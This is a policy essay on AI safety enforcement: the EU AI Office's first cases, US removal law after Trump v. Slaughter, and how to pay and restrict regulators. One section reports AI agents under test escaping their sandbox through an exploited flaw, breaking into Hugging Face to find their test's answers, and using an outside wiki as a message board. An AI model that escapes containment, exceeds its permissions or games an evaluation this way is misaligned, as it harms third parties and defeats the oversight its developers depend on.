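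But the AI Act's Scientific Panel suggests that the claim is too strong. The European Commission recruited 60 experts to advise the AI Office, most of them academics, and its call for applications required them to be independent of any AI provider. Some have worked at a lab, including Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who were both at OpenAI. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least check for conflicts. People can evidently learn to evaluate models and assess risks outside the labs. But it is much harder to learn how a lab runs its internal security without having worked at one, and the AI Office's first big case is about a lab's internal security.

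### The escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. The models' only connection to the internet was through an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, they exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, having reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that around 700 agents took part. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

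The incidents are a useful enforcement case because several authorities had to respond to much the same facts. They also show how much an enforcer depends on what a lab chooses to reveal. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it before OpenAI had traced it to its own test. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it later let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

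California's SB 53 did not help much. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency services office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The law excludes incidents during safety evaluations, and even reportable incidents do not have to be made public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

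Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless announced an investigation before filing the lawsuit in November. Six months before the hearing, a watchdog called the Midas Project had alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3 Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that Bonta's office responded with a general statement that it was committed to enforcing state laws. Bonta is supposed to enforce SB 53, but the allegation attracted far less attention than the hack. An official who wanted publicity would have put the hack first, but so would one who thought it was more dangerous. Bonta's office may also have been investigating the allegation without saying so, since prosecutors often don't discuss an investigation until they bring a case.

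The FTC used consumer protection law instead. Its investigation became public one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). So far, the accord has not protected the labs from federal investigators. On 14 October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also reportedly plans to make senior executives testify.

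### The AI Office's first four months

Until August 2026 the AI Office had no power to compel answers and relied on informal contact, including its "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler, who represents AI providers, calls its approach in that period "very cooperative". Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that on 31 July, after the first disclosures, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

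The office made its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe their security, the access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the information request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. The Commission said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

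This part of the record should most worry people who fear regulatory capture. If friendly conversations spare a lab from formal questions, the best-connected labs will face the least scrutiny. The innocent explanation is that the office already had the information it wanted from those labs, but this became less convincing in October, when the office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were not enough.

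The Commission's tone had hardened by then. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. The AI Act requires such reports "without undue delay". OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. Regnier said "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order" on 11 September, when he also raised the possibility of recalling models.

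On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control. A few days later Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the EU was investigating the two American labs over the hacks. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked the two labs how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

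On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December it had not announced a fine or any other formal decision against either company.

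### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers were already unsure in April 2025 how far the Act reached into development (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions*). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could act once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Both comments appear in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the Euronews report. The summary also says that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

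Scannell's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the text, and courts may hesitate to fine a company for something lawmakers did not foresee. The Commission has better arguments about the exemption's purpose, because letting companies experiment freely makes sense as long as the experiment stays in the laboratory. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though an accidental escape isn't obviously a "test".

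The Commission might be able to avoid part of the dispute. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, although the same exemption may apply. OpenAI's account named both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. A more promising argument is that the exemption would help OpenAI much less if Sol was already on sale in the EU when the test took place.

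If Scannell is right, even an enforcer with perfect motives would have to drop the case, and her critics would probably accuse her of capture. But if he is wrong, an office that dropped the case for fear of losing would have missed a violation. People outside the Commission won't be able to tell these situations apart until a court rules, which may take years.

### What four months can show

Researchers cannot yet tell from the AI Office's record whether the prospect of a job at a lab makes its staff softer or tougher. They would need a reasonable number of decisions, the names of the officials behind them and a record of where those officials went next, none of which they have at the moment.

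Fear of criticism fits the record fairly well. The office preferred private conversations until the hacks were in the news, and then the Commission began issuing public warnings. Leaver's model would predict such a change after a scandal. But the office gained its powers within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, so even a regulator with no fear of criticism would have sent its first formal requests in August. This timing makes the effects of the law and the scandal very hard to separate.

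Someone who suspects overreach could point out that the office is pursuing the two most famous labs under a disputed reading of the law, and that Regnier scolded them before anyone had established a violation. But both companies admit that the incidents happened, and the office had already sent requests to more than 30 companies, most of which would attract no press coverage. There is also no sign yet of the favouritism towards Anthropic that one version of the cause-capture theory would predict, since the Commission has put similar questions to both labs.

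The lack of a fine so far is almost no evidence that the AI Office is captured. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and took two years to fine it. Suppose a determined AI Office had a 2% chance of fining a lab by now, and a captured one had no chance. A lab that had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the office is determined at 49.5%.

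Opening formal proceedings by January would be slightly more informative. If a determined office would do so 80% of the time, and a captured office under this much public pressure 50% of the time, the lab's estimate should rise from 50% to about 62%. (These probabilities are guesses, but it would take very different ones to justify a confident conclusion.)

Enforcement may discourage labs from disclosing failures. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs and now face investigations on both sides of the Atlantic. In July, KQED noted that no other frontier developer had disclosed a containment failure, though others may have had one. Meta has since reported incidents, but the Scientific Panel's experts still worry that many go unreported. If the AI Office punishes labs that disclose failures and never finds the ones that don't, the next lab to lose control of an agent will have a good reason to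 say nothing.

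## Tenure: who can remove the enforcer, and when

An enforcer with no interest in a lab's money or in higher office will usually still want to keep her job. If a president or minister can dismiss her at any time, a lab with allies in government can pressure her through them without offering her anything.

Secure tenure protects an enforcer from the people who could otherwise dismiss her or refuse to reappoint her. It also makes her hard to correct if she is lazy, reckless or wrong. The usual compromise is for-cause removal, which lets a government dismiss an official for neglect or misconduct but not for bringing a case it dislikes.

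### Three kinds of term

Suppose that an enforcer has a strong case against a lab that the president likes, and that each year in her job is worth 10 points more to her than the next best job. If she serves at will, she can expect six more years as long as she stays in favour, but filing the case carries a 50% chance of immediate dismissal. If she is near the end of the first of two possible three-year terms, filing cuts her chance of a second term from 80% to 20%. If she has a single seven-year term, filing costs her nothing that the president controls. (The numbers are invented, and both fixed terms assume for-cause protection while they last.)

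| Term | Expected cost of filing | When the pressure is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| At will | 30 points | All the time |
| Three years, renewable once | 18 points | Before reappointment, then none from the president |
| Seven years, not renewable | 0 points | Near the end, from possible future employers |

Renewable terms produce uneven enforcement. An official may be timid in her third year, when she needs to be reappointed, and bold in her fourth, when she no longer does. A long single term avoids this, and Leaver's electricity data modestly support longer terms. But an official who serves a single term has to find another job afterwards, so law firms and labs become more important to her as the president becomes less important.

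Even if an enforcer who serves at will has the courage to file the case, the president can replace her with someone who will drop it. A fixed term at least lets her finish whatever she can before it runs out.

On the other hand, a government that appoints the wrong person to an AI agency may discover the mistake within months, and waiting seven years to replace them would be very damaging in a field that changes so quickly. If the president controls enforcement, voters who think it is too harsh or too soft can also change it at the next election.

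### Trump v. Slaughter

American law used to let Congress choose between these arrangements. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress gave members of dozens of other commissions similar protection. In his second term President Trump dismissed many of these officials anyway, including the FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter. She sued, and the lower courts ruled for her because the 1935 precedent bound them. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three.

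The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains the reasoning.

1. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person, the president.
2. Anyone else who uses that power must therefore answer to the president, who has to be able to dismiss them at will.
3. The FTC writes binding regulations, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. All of these are uses of executive power.
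4. Congress therefore cannot limit the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners.

In 1935 the Court had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the 2026 opinion, thought later cases had already abandoned that distinction. He also relied on history, especially the first Congress's debates in 1789, when it created the first executive departments. He wrote that "Humphrey's has for decades been a result in search of a rationale" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's*.

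Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that no clause of the Constitution mentions the removal of officials, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She thought the early history was far more mixed than the majority admitted. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, worried that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known the president would control them.

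On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor with a 14-year term, over alleged mortgage fraud before her appointment. The Congressional Research Service says that the Court upheld the governors' protection from dismissal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy describes a narrower result, which seems the safer reading. By five votes to four, the Court refused to lift an order that keeps Cook in office while her case continues, mainly because Trump had not given her a proper chance to respond. It did not finally decide whether he may dismiss her.

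An AI agency could hardly claim a historical tradition like the central bank's. The Cook case also exposes a general weakness of for-cause protection, since a president can go looking for a cause. The protection then depends on whether courts are willing to examine the reason he gives. Roberts wrote that accepting the government's position would in effect have made Cook removable at will.

*Slaughter* leaves open what happens to lower officials. The Constitution distinguishes the heads of agencies from the "inferior officers" who work under them, whom a department head may appoint. The Court had earlier allowed Congress to protect some inferior officers from removal, but only those with limited duties and no power to make policy. In *Slaughter*, it did not say whether that exception survives, or whether a president can personally dismiss someone whom a department head appointed. The protections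 of ordinary civil servants rest partly on the same earlier cases. Investigators who build a case against a lab therefore keep their job security for now, but it is less certain than before, and it doesn't let them file a case their boss has decided to drop.

### What Congress can still do

The head of a federal agency that writes binding AI safety rules or sues labs would be exercising executive power in the *Slaughter* sense, so Congress probably can't protect that person from dismissal. There may be a small exception for a body that only tests models, because the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", and a body that publishes test results isn't obviously doing that. Congress could try giving the chief tester a protected term and leaving the penalties to someone else. But the majority's broader argument covers everyone in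 the executive branch, so a court might reject that arrangement too.

The Congressional Research Service lists several other ways for Congress to limit presidential influence. Their value depends on which kind of favouritism one fears. A president could make an enforcer spare a friendly lab (capture) or pursue a hostile one (overreach). In the earlier example, a lab did better by breaking the rule in either case. An enforcer who serves at will could do both at once, and then neither the president's friends nor his opponents would have a reason to comply.

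**Senate confirmation** gives senators a say over who gets the job, but not over how long that person keeps it. It makes dismissal less attractive to the president, who then has to get a replacement confirmed. But an acting head can often run an agency for months, and a president who wants little enforcement may be content with a vacancy.

**Quorum rules** stop a commission from acting when too few members are in office. They might reassure a lab that a few remaining loyalists won't target it, but they don't reassure a public worried about leniency, because the president can stop the commission from acting by dismissing members. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board fell one member short of its quorum and could not decide cases for most of that year.

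A **supermajority rule** could force a commission's majority to win over at least one member from the other party. This is probably the best protection for a lab that expects persecution, and it can still leave enough deterrence. Suppose it cut the accurate enforcer's chance of punishing a compliant lab from 5% to 1%, and of punishing a violator from 50% to 35%. The deterrent would fall from €270 million to €204 million, which is just enough to deter violations. But the rule only works if the other party has members on the commission. After *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss them, and the agency then can't punish anyone because nobody is left to supply the missing vote.

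**Procedural duties**, such as giving notice, inviting comments and publishing reasons, bind whoever holds the office. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to impose such general rules. They address the public's worry better than the other three options, because having to explain why the agency closed a case would make favours more embarrassing. However, American courts rarely review a decision not to enforce. In the HPE–Juniper case, a procedural law exposed the lobbying, but the settlement still stood.

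The voting rules can therefore give some real protection to a lab that fears persecution. The public gets much less protection against leniency, because almost every device on the list makes it harder for an agency to act, and an agency can be lenient by doing nothing.

### Three directors in four months

Nobody at CAISI can penalise a lab, but its recent history is the best available example of how an American AI body works when its leaders serve at will. (The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

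Collin Burns became its director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, where he had been on the technical staff since December 2024. The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

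One can reasonably argue that someone who has just left a lab should not test that lab's models or its competitors'. It is also natural to suspect that the White House was punishing a company it disliked. Paul Christiano has remained an adviser to CAISI, so a past link to Anthropic does not seem to disqualify everyone, though an adviser is much less prominent than a director. If the White House objected to conflicts of interest, it could have published a rule covering former employees of every lab. Labs would then have known what to expect, instead of having to guess after a sudden dismissal.

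Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over about a week later and resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman would serve as acting director. Raman had become head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), three weeks earlier. In November he was still doing both jobs, and CAISI had no permanent director.

Meanwhile, control has been moving towards the White House. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to two of the president's advisers. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited those advisers to help manage the centre. Trump also named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to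 *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Some public work continues, since NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities.

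A CAISI tester who finds that a favoured lab's model is dangerous, or that an Anthropic model is safe, now has to consider how the president's advisers will react, though nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result.

### Who would hold the power under the new proposals

Several proposals would give the federal government a larger role. None is law, and any bills the current Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends in early January.

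Democratic senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create an AI Risk Board inside NIST. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) records that Warner introduced it on 21 July and that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Commerce and Treasury secretaries and the heads of three agencies would choose the government members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI developers. Members would serve up to three years, renewable once, and would have to leave if they broke the conflict-of-interest rules or could not get a security clearance. The bill does not expressly limit removal to these grounds.

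The board's tenure matters less than it seems because the board would only design tests and recommend good practice. The bill mainly requires labs to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. If a lab failed to do so, NIST's director would notify the US Attorney General, who could seek at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's security guidance. The lab would first get seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. The president can dismiss every official who makes these decisions.

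The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for labs' safety frameworks and license the organisations that check them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House in July, turning part of the Great American AI Act draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

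The clause that creates the Under Secretary's post sets no term and no grounds for dismissal. Under a long-standing rule, the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove her unless a statute says otherwise, so the Commerce Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary at will. If Congress added a protected term, it would raise the question that *Slaughter* left open. The old exception for inferior officers probably wouldn't apply, because it covers officers with no policymaking power and the Under Secretary would write regulations.

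The bill's penalties are more serious than the states'. A lab that broke the transparency and reporting rules, which include a duty to follow its own safety framework, could pay up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost up to $365 million. The US Attorney General could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the labs' incident reports.

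That last provision may do more for credibility than any rule about the Under Secretary, because the president can't dismiss a state attorney general. But if the US Attorney General sues a lab first, no state can sue it for the same violations while the federal case is running. If a state sues first, a later federal case pauses the state's case, which can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a lab might therefore sue it and quickly agree to a lenient settlement, although a court would have to decide whether the settlement counted as a binding decision on the merits.

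Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles rather than a bill. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST's experts set safety standards and that the riskiest models stay off the market until an independent audit confirms they meet those standards. Her party takes control of the Senate in January, so the framework matters more than its current status suggests.

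Anthropic is lobbying for its own bill, according to a Politico report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the labs, which could pay them as long as the payment didn't affect their independence. According to the article, Commerce would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model. If so, Anthropic is asking Congress to give this power to the department whose testing centre dropped a director over his work for Anthropic. This is some evidence that the company didn't design the bill to secure friendly treatment, at least from this administration.

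| Proposal | Who appoints the key officials | Who can dismiss them | Who can act against a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | Cabinet secretaries and agency heads | Unclear for the board; the president for the enforcers | US Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general |
| Cantwell's framework | President and Senate, for NIST's director | President | Congress would have to decide |
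| Anthropic's draft | President and Senate, for the Commerce Secretary | President | Commerce Department |

A separate bill from Obernolte would write CAISI into law. A House committee approved it in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Enacting it would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but a law that establishes an office doesn't by itself protect the person who runs it from removal.

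A Senate bill that barely mentions tenure may affect it more than any other proposal. The bill, drafted by Senate negotiators, would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). State attorneys general have ambitions of their own, and a $3 million fine is small. But if Congress removed their power to enforce AI safety laws, all the remaining enforcers would answer to the president. Labs would face one set of rules instead of several, and they would also have only one politician to win over.

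### The AI Office and the independent regulators

The EU's GDPR requires national data protection authorities to act with "complete independence". Their members serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2012 Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority, more than two years before the commissioner's term was due to end. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke an earlier version of these rules. It reasoned that a regulator who can lose office early may start obeying politicians in advance.

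The AI Office has no such protection because it is part of the Commission department responsible for digital policy. Its head answers to that department's leadership and ultimately to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Permanent Commission officials are hard to dismiss, but their superiors can move them to other work. The AI Act also gives the power to fine to the Commission, whose 27 members are politicians with many other concerns, including trade with the United States.

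This has already mattered in competition enforcement. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology when the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly objected and the decision was delayed. The Commission announced a €2.95 billion fine later the same week, and Google gave up nothing in return for the delay. But an American lab could reasonably conclude that its government can influence the Commission's decisions in a way that it couldn't influence an independent regulator's.

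Independence would not necessarily make the AI Office a better enforcer. Ireland's DPC has always had full legal independence, yet it proposed no fine for Meta's data transfers, and its peers overruled it. Members of Italy's Garante had seven-year terms and are now under criminal investigation. The Commission also has an advantage over the DPC, because it doesn't depend on taxes from the companies it regulates, and its commissioners are unlikely to treat OpenAI leniently to protect jobs in Dublin.

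Independence would help most against a sudden political deal, such as a promise to drop a case in exchange for lower tariffs, and very little if officials are cautious by temperament or unsure of the technology. Creating a separate agency would also require new legislation, and EU case law limits how much discretion lawmakers can give to a body outside the Commission. For at least the next few years, a lab in trouble with the AI Office will be able to appeal to the commissioners above it.

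## Staffing: pay, recruitment and limits on later jobs

Secure tenure is of little use if capable people don't want the job. An agency that enforces AI safety law needs people who can judge whether a lab's test results are convincing, and the labs want to hire the same people. The agency can compete by offering higher pay, a better career inside government or fewer restrictions on later jobs, but these choices also affect how staff behave while they work there.

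### What governments and labs pay

The AI Office hopes to hire about 40 contract staff in 2027 to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act, if the EU budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists roles for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The specialists may evaluate models and investigate possible breaches. EU Jobs Aggregator, a recruitment site, puts basic pay at the bottom of the specialists' grade at €4,449 a month. A 16% allowance for people who move from abroad would raise that to about €62,000 a year. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 for earlier posts at the office.

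The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models but cannot penalise labs, supplements civil service salaries with a "technical allowance". Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement lists a base salary of £44,195 at the level it expects for the job, which the allowance roughly doubles. Anthropic, which recruits for similar work in the same city, advertised a London alignment research post at £250,000 to £270,000 in January 2026 and at £260,000 to £370,000 by June, according to Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

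| Job | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|
| AI Office, earlier posts | $55,000–$120,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, model transparency researcher | £85,000–£95,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, highest level | £145,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher in London | £260,000–£370,000, plus shares |
| Anthropic, engineer testing for dangerous capabilities in San Francisco | $320,000–$850,000 |

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* describes the team for the last job, and a job-board copy of the Anthropic advertisement lists the pay. CAISI would struggle to compete with that pay, because ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000 even in expensive cities.

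A lab pays roughly three or four times as much as the British government for comparable work, before counting shares. Some people accept a pay cut anyway, and the institute's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute can offer them access to unreleased models from several labs, which no single lab can.

Matching the labs' pay would cost little compared with the fines at stake. Raising forty specialists' salaries from £90,000 to £300,000 would cost £8.4 million a year, while the fine in the earlier example was €600 million. The obstacle is political, since each specialist would earn far more than the prime minister.

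The United States has made an exception of this kind for finance. Congress let the main bank regulators set their own pay scales in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, and later let the SEC do the same. Salaries at these agencies are still far below those at a large bank or law firm, but the exemption shows that a legislature will sometimes pay regulators more than other civil servants when it fears losing them.

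### Promotion and performance pay

An agency can also reward good work with promotion. In *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, Kalmenovitz (2019) matched 3,178 civil cases that the SEC filed between 2002 and 2017 with the payroll records of 1,914 enforcement lawyers. Lawyers who brought more cases were promoted faster. Promotion raised pay by about 23% on average, but the size of the rise varied between offices and grades.

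Offices where promotion was worth more filed more cases. Within a grade, lower-paid lawyers, who had the most to gain from promotion, also filed more. Moving from weak incentives (the 10th percentile) to strong ones (the 90th) raised a lawyer's chance of bringing a case by 11 percentage points, or 16% of the average.

Offices with steep pay scales might have brought more cases because they had better lawyers. Kalmenovitz's best evidence against this comes from 2002, when the SEC moved its staff to a new pay system and rounded each salary up to the next step. Lawyers who got a large increase from the rounding had less to gain from promotion, and they brought fewer cases. This test covers only a small part of the sample, but the size of the increase was unrelated to the lawyers' ability.

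The lawyers with more to gain brought more complicated cases and more allegations of serious fraud, although Velikonja's work on SEC statistics would lead one to expect the extra cases to be easy ones. They also obtained tougher settlements, according to the version published in 2021. But the study can't show whether the defendants deserved this treatment, and a lawyer competing for promotion may also push a weak case too far.

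Tying yearly raises to performance can also lead more regulators to leave. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026), in *Escaping Pay for Performance*, studied nine American financial agencies that replaced mostly automatic raises with merit-based ones between 1981 and 2006. Among the regulators who stayed, the chance of contributing to a new regulatory document rose by 62% to 68%. But departures from government rose by 43% to 57%, especially where staff had less reason to trust the evaluations. Those who left after a reform started their first private job on salaries 53% higher than those of comparable leavers from other agencies. Employers may have learned from the evaluations whom to hire. Higher pay in general, by contrast, reduced turnover in the paper's model.

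The AI Office's new posts neither pay much nor offer much of a career. The contracts last one year, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. A specialist who joins in 2027 needs her managers' approval to stay on, and must find another job by 2033 however well she does. If she expects to work for a lab afterwards, she has little to gain inside the Commission that would outweigh the prospect of that job.

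### What cooling-off rules forbid

A cooling-off rule can restrict whom a former official contacts, which cases she works on or which jobs she takes. American federal law mostly restricts contacts and cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*, former officials may never represent a private party on a specific matter they handled in government. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old agency.

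The contact ban still lets former officials help clients with matters before their old agency. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) gives the example of a senior SEC lawyer who joins a defence firm. For a year she can't write to SEC staff on a client's behalf or sit in a meeting with them, but she can tell her colleagues exactly what to write and how to run the meeting. She can also lobby Congress about the SEC herself. POGO made the same complaint about Khuzami's move to Kirkland & Ellis. It also found that between 2001 and 2010 more than 170 former SEC enforcement staff disclosed plans to represent clients before the agency within two years of leaving.

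Former European Commission staff must report new jobs for two years after they leave, and the Commission can forbid a job that relates to their recent work and could conflict with its interests. The deterrent effect depends on how often the Commission refuses.

A narrower rule bars an official only from firms she has dealt with. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before joining a bank they recently examined. Such a rule suits AI enforcement well. In the earlier example, an enforcer whose only possible employers were Labs A, B and C could expect €200,000 a year if she dropped the case against Lab A but €175,000 if she won it.

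Now suppose a rule bars her from Lab A whatever she decides. If she drops the case, only B and C can bid for her, and her expected salary falls to €150,000. If she wins, it is still €175,000, because Lab A would not have hired her anyway. Winning now raises her expected salary by €25,000 a year compared with dropping the case, instead of lowering it by the same amount.

If an investigator is banned from later working for a lab she investigated, the ban has to begin when she joins the case, or she could escape it by closing the file early. It also has to cover consulting for the lab and working for its law firm. If she investigates every lab, the ban covers the whole industry, so an agency that wants a narrower ban should assign investigators to particular companies.

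### Staff who turn down pay rises

The American one-year contact ban applies to officials whose basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials can therefore avoid the ban by earning slightly less. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao examined nearly 22 million yearly payroll records from 2004 to 2021 and found unusual clusters of staff just below the threshold in 33 federal agencies, including the SEC. They estimated that about 49% of the staff in those agencies were willing to give up an average of $6,400 a year to stay below it.

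Those figures are uncertain, since a draft from three months earlier put them at 31% and $11,000. The evidence for the clustering itself is much stronger. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2014, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only when the exemption ended. Staff in these clusters had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, so they were not weak performers stuck at the top of a pay grade. Their progress slowed as they came near the threshold, and they were more likely to leave government and to become lobbyists.

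When the SEC's exemption ended, researchers could also test the two main views of the revolving door. The change made outside jobs less valuable to lawyers above the threshold but not to those below it. The quid pro quo view predicts that the lawyers above the threshold became tougher, while the skill view predicts that they made less effort.

Lawyers above the threshold became tougher, filing more cases than those just below it, including more contested cases and more that alleged fraud. This supports the quid pro quo view, against the earlier finding that SEC lawyers who later joined specialist defence firms were tougher.

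One weakness of the test is that 94% of the lawyers near the threshold were below it after the change, which implies only about 60 yearly observations above it. Anyone who crossed the threshold by then knew that doing so would limit their later jobs, so these were probably the people least interested in leaving, and they may have been keener enforcers all along. The study also found that agencies with clusters had about 15% fewer paperwork rules than others, but agencies differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence about motives.

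A government can stop staff from taking lower pay to avoid the ban by applying it to everyone who investigates or decides cases, whatever they earn. Lengthening the ban while keeping the pay threshold would do much less. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao 2023) estimates that a two-year ban reduces leniency by only 0.5%, because staff give up nearly twice as much pay to avoid it. In the same model, doubling the expected penalty for leniency, for instance by making detection twice as likely, cuts leniency by half but also reduces the supply of recruits by 4.1%. The model assumes that leniency improves an official's job prospects, so these estimates are useful only to someone who already accepts the quid pro quo view.

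### Do bans put off good applicants?

The usual objection to strict rules is that able people won't apply. In the same model, a two-year ban reduces the supply of recruits by only 0.13%. This result offers limited reassurance because the researchers assumed how strongly recruits respond to lifetime pay instead of measuring it, and most officials in the model could avoid the ban.

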